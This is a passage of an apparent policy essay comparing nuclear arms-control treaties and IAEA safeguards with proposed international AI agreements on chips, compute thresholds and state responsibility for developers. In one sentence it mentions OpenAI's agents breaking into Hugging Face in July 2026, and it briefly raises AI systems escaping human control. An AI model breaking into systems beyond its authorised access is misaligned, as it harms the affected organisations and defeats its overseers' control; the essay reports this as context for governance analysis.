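The members met in New York that spring under Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat. Article X allowed them to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and several other countries proposed renewable terms of 25 years, which would have preserved their leverage. But more than 100 countries, a clear majority, sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. Many of them cared more about binding their neighbours permanently than about bargaining with the nuclear powers.

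Dhanapala avoided a vote by assembling a package that the conference accepted. It gave the nuclear powers a permanent treaty in exchange for stronger reviews every five years and a list of goals, including a comprehensive test ban by 1996 and talks on ending the production of bomb material. Arab governments objected that Israel was outside the treaty, and the United States, Britain and Russia won their support by sponsoring a resolution for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

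Most of these commitments went unfulfilled. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The talks on bomb material never got going, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The non-nuclear states had given up their leverage before getting what they bargained for.

The nuclear powers' record on disarmament is better than this list suggests. Robichaud puts the combined American and Soviet arsenals at 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. In January 2025, all nine nuclear-armed states held 12,241, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to figures from a Stockholm research institute in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The two largest arsenals had thus shrunk by roughly 80%. But the end of the Cold War and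 bilateral treaties contributed more to this reduction than pressure under Article VI did, and the last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

### The failure of 2026

The Review Conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The final dispute was over a clause saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to a decision, so no delegation had to block it openly.

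Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on its focus on a single regional issue and notes that regional disputes also sank the 2015 and 2022 conferences. Requiring every delegation to accept a text also makes failure likely. If each of 130 delegations independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all would accept it only about 27% of the time. The treaty's 1995 extension, by contrast, legally needed only a majority.

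Iran was not the only cause. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes widespread indifference to the final draft, even among the treaty's traditional supporters, because so little was left in it. The draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their weapons or rely on them less. At the same conference, American, Chinese and Russian officials publicly criticised one another's arsenals. The collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe had outlasted the Cold War, at least where all five wanted to avoid the same obligation.

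The deleted phrases included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). They also included a reference to human control over nuclear weapons, although Biden and Xi had both published a promise on that subject in 2024. A paragraph on stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries was removed too. Articles I and II had not mentioned that practice almost sixty years earlier.

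The failure did not change any state's legal obligations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that it was wrong to expect other states to keep their promises while they themselves neglected Article VI. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the main parts of the bargain.

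### Withholding the technology

The treaty also gave its supporters grounds to refuse nuclear sales to some countries. In 1974 a committee of suppliers published a "trigger list" of the items that Article III lets members export to non-nuclear states only under safeguards. India's test that year used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then began meeting in London, where they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on stricter guidelines for sensitive sales. The Soviet Union was a founding member, so each superpower could expect the other not to undercut it.

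The United States also pressed its allies individually. In the mid-1970s it urged South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and South Korea, which relied on American troops, agreed. Pressure worked less well on countries whose help the United States needed, such as Pakistan, which went on to acquire nuclear weapons. Maddux and Macdonald's forum quotes Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, saying of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

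Many developing countries complained that these controls took back what Article IV had given them. The suppliers could answer that access depended on a country's conduct, since from 1992 a country could buy major nuclear items if it accepted inspection of all its nuclear activity. The group weakened this argument in 2008 when, at American urging, it exempted India from the rule. India could then buy reactors and fuel for its civilian plants while keeping its weapons and staying out of the treaty, although other countries had given up the bomb to get access to the same trade.

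### Proposals to trade restraint for AI

Several writers have proposed a similar exchange based on AI chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead an agreement with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home under common safety standards, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep high-risk models and the means to build them from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for accepting the other two commitments. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its access to chips.

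The leverage comes from a concentrated industry. When O'Keefe wrote, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and a single Dutch company made the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Chips for Peace* is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the leading states would have to follow the safety standards themselves, but national governments would enforce them. O'Keefe concedes this works best while private companies do most of the development, since a government may be reluctant to regulate its own projects or national champions.

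*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more automatic exchange, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) favour "NPT+", which combines non-proliferation with norms of use, so states that already have the technology would accept rules on how they use it.

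| Arrangement | What leading states give up | What other states give up | What other states get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPT | Passing weapons on | Nuclear weapons, and freedom from inspection | Civilian technology, neighbours' restraint and a promise of disarmament talks |
| Chips for Peace | Unregulated frontier AI and part of the gains from it | Unregulated frontier AI and help to non-members | A choice of models, computing power, training or cash |
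| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip sales to uncertified countries | Freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated | The right to import advanced chips |
| NPT+ | Uses of AI that the norms forbid | The most dangerous AI | Limits on how the leaders use theirs |

India's objection applies to all of these proposals to some degree. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves warn that a club of advanced states may deepen the division between countries that have the technology and those that don't. O'Keefe proposes letting the recipients decide which benefits they want and involving them from the start, though he admits that some of them already think the IAEA's assistance programmes have fallen short. The experience of 1995 suggests another safeguard, which is that an AI agreement could expire after a few years unless a majority of the recipients voted to renew it. This would keep pressure on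 the leading states to deliver benefits, but each country would be less sure that its neighbours would stay bound.

### Whether models or chips can replace reactors

A reactor was a strong incentive because few countries could build one and nobody gave them away. Access to AI models is a weaker incentive because companies publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by months. A country shut out of an agreement would therefore lose only whatever lead the closed models had at the time. Suppose that each year of AI progress adds 1% to a country's output and the open models lag by six months. Exclusion would then keep the country's output about 0.5% lower than it could have been. Avoiding that loss is worth something to the country, but may not persuade it to give up an independent AI programme.

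The leading states could make exclusion from the agreement more damaging by stopping companies from publishing capable models. But they would be taking away something other countries now get free and offering it back on conditions. Governments without frontier AI would hardly see this as generous, and a rival supplier outside the agreement could win them over by continuing to publish its models.

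The lag may matter more for security. If attackers can use a new model to find software flaws, a defender whose model is six months behind is exposed for those six months. Early access for the people who protect hospitals and power grids might therefore be a better incentive than general access.

Chips are closer to reactors. They are expensive and hard to make, and a country needs them to run an open model for millions of people as well as to train one. They also raise the same problem as Atoms for Peace, since a data centre that serves a national health system can also be used to train a dangerous model. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement and keep the computing power and model weights it had received.

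The seriousness of that danger depends on the form of the benefit. A supplier can cut off access to a model on its own servers within minutes. Chips on the recipient's soil stay there if the recipient breaks the agreement, although they fall behind newer ones within a few years, and copied weights cannot be taken back. Recipients will tend to prefer the forms that are harder to withdraw, because a service that a foreign company can switch off gives them little independence. Cash, which O'Keefe also lists, avoids the technical risk but depends on rich countries continuing to pay.

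### The American chip rules of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. China could not freely buy the best American chips, but Chinese companies were renting them in data centres abroad. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is far below the tens of thousands of chips or more that leading developers use for frontier training.

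The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later starts selling this much capacity to such a customer must get American permission. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil joined a list of about 40 countries to which exporters need a licence to ship any advanced chips, though companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption.

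Washington said the rule was meant to ensure that its existing controls "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in other countries. It described the five added countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Beijing called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its own law to dealings between other countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said the rule broke with understandings between the two sides. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

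The rule makes sense as a way of closing a loophole, and some host countries were already taking similar steps. Malaysia's trade minister had said a week earlier that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But the rule offers China nothing in return for compliance. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the restriction depends on where a customer has its headquarters. A Chinese company would therefore still need a licence even if it accepted every safety test its American competitors undergo. The nuclear suppliers' rule of 1992, by contrast, set out what a country had to do to become eligible.

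The closest Cold War parallel is therefore CoCom, the committee through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. O'Keefe says his scheme might look much like it at first. CoCom was aimed at the Soviet Union, whereas the group that met in London in the 1970s included it. The difference matters because China, unlike the targets of the London group, can build an alternative supply. The longer the controls last, the more reason China has to develop its own chips, and the less valuable a later offer of American chips will be.

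The US government could still make the controls part of an exchange by publishing conditions under which Chinese companies could rent more computing power. For example, the companies might have to let outsiders confirm that they were not using it to train a model above an agreed size. O'Keefe thinks devices built into the chips might provide that confirmation without exposing too many secrets, but nobody yet knows how well the devices would withstand a government determined to defeat them.

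## Defining what is limited and keeping the definition current

Any agreement to limit AI has to define what members may and may not do. The negotiators of the two 1960s treaties did this in broad terms that left many details open, and their rules have lasted almost sixty years. A rule for AI would probably need a numerical threshold, which would start going out of date as soon as governments agreed on it.

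### What the treaties left undefined

The NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to manufacture "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", but it defines neither the devices nor the word "manufacture". The reference to other devices covers explosives meant for digging canals, which is why India objected to it. Work that stops short of a device can remain lawful. A member may enrich uranium (raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) and separate plutonium from used fuel, provided it accepts safeguards. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that building a prototype or making parts useful only in a bomb would count as manufacture, but enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under safeguards would not.

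Governments could agree to this rule because it left civilian industry alone, but the rule also lets a country come close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes a 1968 State Department paper that concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be closest to a military capability.

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" from orbit without defining the second phrase. Governments usually use a UN commission's 1948 definition, which lists atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, plus future weapons of comparable destructive effect. The treaty also doesn't define where space begins or what counts as an orbit, and the Soviet orbital missile exposed the second gap. These gaps have done little harm because governments were concerned about nuclear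 weapons, and nobody disputed what those were.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

Political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the equipment looks different, whether both uses come from the same development work, whether governments deploy them differently, and how fast one can turn into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, a government must look closely to catch cheating, and this also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement if integration is high.

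States can often work around one of these problems. When both occur together, governments refuse to allow the inspections that would make an agreement trustworthy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear, from 1945 | Low | Low | The NPT, with intrusive inspections |
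| Space, 1957–1970 | High | Low | The Outer Space Treaty, which states checked with their own sensors |
| Space, from 1970 | Low | High | Repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons, but no agreement |
| AI | Low | High | Predicted failure of controls on military AI |

The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the NPT needed inspectors. States could accept inspections because seeing a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military concern.

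By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to confirm this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could reveal too much about other American systems.

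Early space technology's high rating for distinguishability applies only to violations big enough to matter at the time. American intelligence could identify a large orbital weapons programme, but not every warhead.

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases, and found strong support in 23 of the cases. They themselves rated the cases and judged how well each fit the theory. One of the five cases in the dead zone is motor vehicles, for which they list no attempt at an agreement, so the lack of an agreement is weak evidence that the technology was the obstacle. AI is not among the 24 technologies, and their prediction about it comes from applying the theory in their conclusion.

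It can also become easier or harder to tell a weapon from similar civilian technology. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected them. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and in 1972 the two governments agreed to limit missile launchers. A later treaty, START I, kept the difference clear by forbidding both sides to base long-range missiles at space-launch sites. An AI agreement could similarly require that AI chips be kept in separate buildings from ordinary computers.

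### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Many specialists think the nuclear model can't fit AI at all. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is a general-purpose technology whose most common uses will be commercial or in military support work. They add that suppliers can't withhold any ingredient of AI as they can uranium and plutonium, because chips get past controls and competitors eventually catch up. AI's value also rises gradually as models improve, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology in wide use.

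Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that no setting separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. A model that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They contrast this with nuclear technology, where they see hard lines between peaceful and military use.

The contrast between nuclear technology and AI is weaker than Klyman and Piliero suggest. A 1963 American intelligence estimate found the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". France has separated plutonium for decades to make reactor fuel, although Klyman and Piliero write that doing so has no peaceful purpose. The NPT's inspectors also spend their time at reactors and fuel plants, which are not weapons. AI differs in how much else depends on it. An inspector in a large data centre may be near the records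 of banks, hospitals and the army, as well as the owner's trade secrets.

Supporters of a limit reply that it need only cover the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford. A limit on size applies whether the customer is a hospital or an army, so inspectors would not have to tell civilian AI from military AI. This removes part of the detection problem in Vaynman and Volpe's theory, although inspections could still expose secrets.

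The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an encouraging precedent for a compute limit. Ships were widely used in trade and war, but governments still limited battleships by displacement and relied on their own intelligence services to check compliance. However, a battleship looks different from a cargo ship, while a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one. A compute limit would therefore need more monitoring than the naval limits did.

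The reply also does little to answer the point about gradual value. If models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for crime and most military work, as Horowitz and Kahn suggest they may be, a limit on the largest training runs will not affect those uses. Such a limit makes most sense for dangers that appear only in systems more capable than any that exist, such as a superintelligence that its developers cannot control.

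### Compute, capability or use

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed example of a compute limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Developers could keep using existing models, but could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training to each.

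At full speed, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, two years to reach the draft's ban threshold, and two centuries to reach 10²⁶. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded the ban threshold by mid-2025, including the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

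People drafting limits on AI would prefer to limit capability itself, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Compute is easier to estimate in advance, but a limit must still define which compute counts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes disagreement over whether to count only a model's initial training or also later refinement and the computing it uses to answer questions. The choice matters because developers can now improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which a rule that counts only training would miss.

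A capability threshold would target the danger more directly. Governments could, for example, forbid the release of any model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. But developers can test for this ability only once the model exists, and by then someone could steal its weights. Tests may also miss abilities, and rival governments could argue for months over whether a test was fair.

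The draft's definition of superintelligence covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that in full, so the draft treats any unauthorised development that breaks its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Under the NPT, governments have had to argue about the purpose of ambiguous nuclear work. The draft's presumption would avoid such arguments, but it would also treat a company that exceeded the limits for a harmless reason as if it had meant to build superintelligence.

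Limits on how AI is used can be set without measuring the model. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour when they can't verify limits on a technology. Klyman and Piliero cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet warships but not the ships themselves, and has therefore survived changes in naval technology. They want the United States and China to promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, modelled on the 2015 pledge in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced cyber theft of intellectual property. That example is discouraging, because by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge.

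States can also detect violations of a limit on use only after someone has acted, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge. They can tolerate that delay for a propaganda campaign, but not for an irreversible accident. And a promise about how people use AI would not restrain a system that has escaped their control.

Negotiators could use compute to decide which developers to supervise, and then use test results to decide what those developers may do. The Scher draft takes this approach for training runs between its two thresholds, where its technical body can examine a model during training and order a pause if worrying abilities appear. The European Union's AI Act has a milder version. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer but does not ban the model.

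### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It took effect only in 1990, but a kiloton was still the same unit it had been in 1974. A given amount of compute, however, produces a more capable model each year, because developers find better algorithms, prepare better data and waste less computation.

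If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ after t years. With threefold annual improvement, it will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years; with sixfold, about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The table also shows how long it would take for the operations needed for the same capability to fall below the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ |
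| --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 |

Researchers disagree about which row is right. A widely used 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on data from 2012 to 2023, puts the improvement for initial training at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists that figure with two others, which imply improvements of about threefold and fourfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, citing a 2024 study.

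Some newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly improvement between 2023 and 2025 at 16 to 60 times, counting refinement after initial training. It measures how quickly developers match a level that others have already reached, which is the relevant figure for a country trying to catch up while staying below a threshold. MIRI wants the ban, so outside criticism of its estimate is useful. One critic, responding on the forum LessWrong, called it an overestimate but also thought a threefold yearly improvement was too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly improvements from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it describes this method as quite unreliable.

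Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. That uncertainty may be as much of a problem for a treaty as the speed of the decline, because each government could choose the estimate that supported the threshold it wanted.

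Past rates of algorithmic improvement may not continue under a compute cap, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that two innovations could account for most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023: a switch to an early form of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs grow, so stopping that growth might also stop some of the improvement. But Epoch AI suspects that most recent progress comes from better data, which developers could keep improving under a cap.

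A fixed compute cap would still slow AI development, even as efficiency gains weakened it. The compute used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. With efficiency improving threefold a year, this is equivalent to fifteenfold annual growth. A developer already at the cap would still get threefold growth from efficiency alone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise assumes that a compute limit would not pause AI development, even if it were below the amount developers commonly use.

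To stop progress altogether, governments would have to lower the threshold as efficiency improved. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a ban that started at 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² in just over four years, which would cover what sixteen chips can do in a week. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. A single discovery could also outpace any schedule for lowering the threshold. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

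For these reasons their draft also restricts research into more efficient AI. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea and accept them only because they see no other way to keep the threshold meaningful. The restrictions would go well beyond the NPT, whose Article IV protects research into peaceful nuclear energy. A government that accepts inspectors in its data centres might still refuse to limit which algorithms its computer scientists may study.

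### Broad promises and adjustable numbers

The NPT took about five years from the start of serious talks in Geneva, which Asterisk dates to 1965, to its entry into force in March 1970. Threefold annual improvement compounds to 243-fold over five years, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations set when talks began would have allowed, by the time the treaty took effect, a model that originally needed 2.4 × 10²⁶. The Outer Space Treaty took only 17 months from Johnson's proposal to entry into force, but even in that time the same limit would have loosened almost fivefold. Negotiators could avoid this loosening by choosing the number last, but they would then need a way to keep changing it.

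Neither treaty offers a good way to keep its definitions current. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's governing board, and members must then ratify it. Members have never amended either treaty. The broad wording has lasted partly because governments put the technical details elsewhere. Each country negotiates its safeguards with the IAEA, suppliers maintain their own list of controlled exports, and stronger inspection rules came in a separate protocol that states can decline.

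The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a faster procedure. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them six months later without ratification. But adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment. An AI treaty could similarly state its purpose in the main text and keep its compute threshold in an annex.

To keep a threshold from loosening by more than a factor of two, members would have to revise the annex every seven or eight months if efficiency improved threefold a year, and every four or five months if it improved sixfold. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft that borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, would have members review the threshold at least once a year. Annual reviews might be enough at the lower estimates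 of efficiency gains.

The Scher draft allows quicker changes. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would expire after thirty days unless a council, initially the United States and China, approved it unanimously. If either country objected, the old threshold would return and become less effective as algorithms improved. A country that was gaining from new algorithms could therefore weaken the agreement by refusing to update the threshold.

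Reversing the default would remove this advantage. The annex could lower the threshold by a fixed proportion each year unless both governments voted to stop, so a veto would no longer loosen the limit. But if progress was slower than expected, developers would lose the right to train harmless models. The draft's exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars would reduce this problem but not remove it.

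Governments may also want to raise the threshold as safety research improves. Finke imagines a series of increases, each requiring evidence that the danger has fallen. But the most meaningful conditions, such as progress in keeping advanced AI under control, are hard to judge without dispute. He therefore recommends a fixed initial period while a new organisation works out the conditions for later development. This would let governments sign before agreeing on what counts as safe, but it would postpone the hardest definition.

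### Making governments answer for companies

A threshold in a treaty binds governments, but companies train most frontier models. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty addresses the same problem. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow private business. Under their compromise, companies may operate in space, but their government must authorise them and is responsible for what they do there.

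Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, private space activity counts as national activity, so a government can't excuse a breach by showing that a company acted alone. This is stricter than ordinary international law, which usually holds a government responsible for a company's conduct only if the government directed the company or failed in a duty of its own.

The rule depends on national licensing, which can fail. In January 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, launched four very small satellites on an Indian rocket after the American communications regulator had refused permission, partly because they might be hard to track. The company later paid $900,000 in a settlement with the regulator. Article VI had not prevented the launch, but under it an American company clearly needed a government's permission.

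An equivalent article for AI would require governments to license frontier training before it began and supervise developers for as long as they trained and ran the models. The United States would need new legislation to do this, and China would need more technical staff. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July 2026, Beijing could have cited the article to demand an explanation from Washington. Klyman and Piliero think holding governments responsible in this way would give them a reason to make their companies behave.

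Deciding which government is responsible would be harder for AI than for space activities. A company may have its headquarters in one country, train a model in a second and sell access in a third. The American chip rule of November 2026 is based on where a customer has its headquarters, but the country that hosts the data centre is better placed to inspect it. A treaty could make both governments responsible, so that a developer could not escape supervision by moving its computers. No government can continuously supervise a model with published weights, because anyone can copy it. A strict version of the Outer Space Treaty's Article VI would therefore push governments to restrict publication.

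By contrast, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. The companies promised a board committee, internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

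An outside auditor could provide some of the continuous supervision required. But the accord does not make governments answerable to each other for what companies do, and it does not bind developers that did not sign it. Congress could partly address this by making an independent audit a condition of a federal licence for frontier training and requiring auditors to report violations to a regulator. The United States would then have a legal means of enforcing a compute threshold at home if it agreed to one with China.

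## How nuclear inspection works and what it has missed

If the United States and China agreed on a compute threshold, each would want to know whether the other was complying. IAEA safeguards are the longest-running international system for checking a comparable promise. They are good at keeping track of nuclear material that a government has declared. Their worst failure, in Iraq before 1991, involved plants the government had kept secret, and most of the reforms since then have tried to make such plants easier to detect.

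### From declaration to report

A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the NPT signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and declares the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. For each reactor, fuel plant and store, it also describes the layout, the form of the material and how the material moves through the building. Inspectors check that the building matches the description, then divide the building into areas small enough for them to measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves.

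A facility's operator measures its nuclear material and keeps the records, and the government sends reports to the IAEA. Inspectors independently check a sample of the entries. They count and identify items, weigh containers, and use radiation detectors to measure the material without opening the containers. They also send small amounts of material to laboratories, which can measure its composition much more precisely.

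Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. A camera above a pond of used reactor fuel records whether a crane has lifted anything out. If the seal is intact and the pictures show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements.

Inspectors usually verify a plant's full inventory of nuclear material once a year, and they return more often if the material would be easy to turn into a bomb. Analysts in Vienna then compare the plant's records with the measurements and with other information such as satellite images. A broken seal, a refusal to allow access or an unexplained discrepancy involving enough material for a bomb counts as a possible anomaly, which the agency has to resolve. The agency reports its conclusions to its Board of Governors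 once a year.

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes the aim of safeguards as "credible assurances", because absolute assurance is impossible. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking its own uranium, so they can only try to deter it by making early detection likely.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a first bomb. It also estimates how long a prepared government would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The last column lists the timeliness goals from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, which set how quickly inspectors should notice the loss of a significant quantity.

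| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

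The goals for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium allow inspectors more time than conversion takes. A government that had prepared everything else in advance could turn stolen metal into bomb parts in ten days, while inspectors working to the one-month goal might not yet have returned. The conversion times leave out transport and final assembly, so inspectors have slightly more time than these figures suggest. The quantities are also disputed. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could build one with much less than 8 kg.

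The agency relaxes these goals for states in which it has found no sign of secret nuclear work, but it still applies them to Iran. In July 2025, after attacks on Iranian nuclear sites had interrupted inspections, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency's goal for highly enriched uranium was one month.

### Checking a store

Counting works well when the material comes in separate, identifiable items. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A government that wants 8 kg has to empty four cans. If inspectors choose n cans at random and measure them, the chance that they miss all four empty ones is

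(200 − n)(199 − n)(198 − n)(197 − n) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197).

If inspectors check 87 cans, the chance that they find no empty ones is just under 10%, so they have a 90% chance of finding at least one. The IAEA uses 90% as its "high" detection probability when it plans such checks. Its "low" probability is 20%, which would require checking only 11 cans.

To avoid detection by the count, a government could take 40 grams from each of the 200 cans, which would also yield 8 kg. Every can would then be 2% short, which a rough radiation reading might miss but one precise laboratory measurement could detect. Inspectors therefore combine quick tests on many items with exact tests on a few. They also have to consider dummy items, false records, and plutonium borrowed from another plant for the day of the visit. Inspecting both plants at the same time, or at short notice, makes borrowing harder.

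### Why the accounts fail at a large plant

Plutonium in a plant that dissolves used fuel and separates its contents takes the form of liquids and powders, so inspectors cannot count it. They calculate a material balance instead:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

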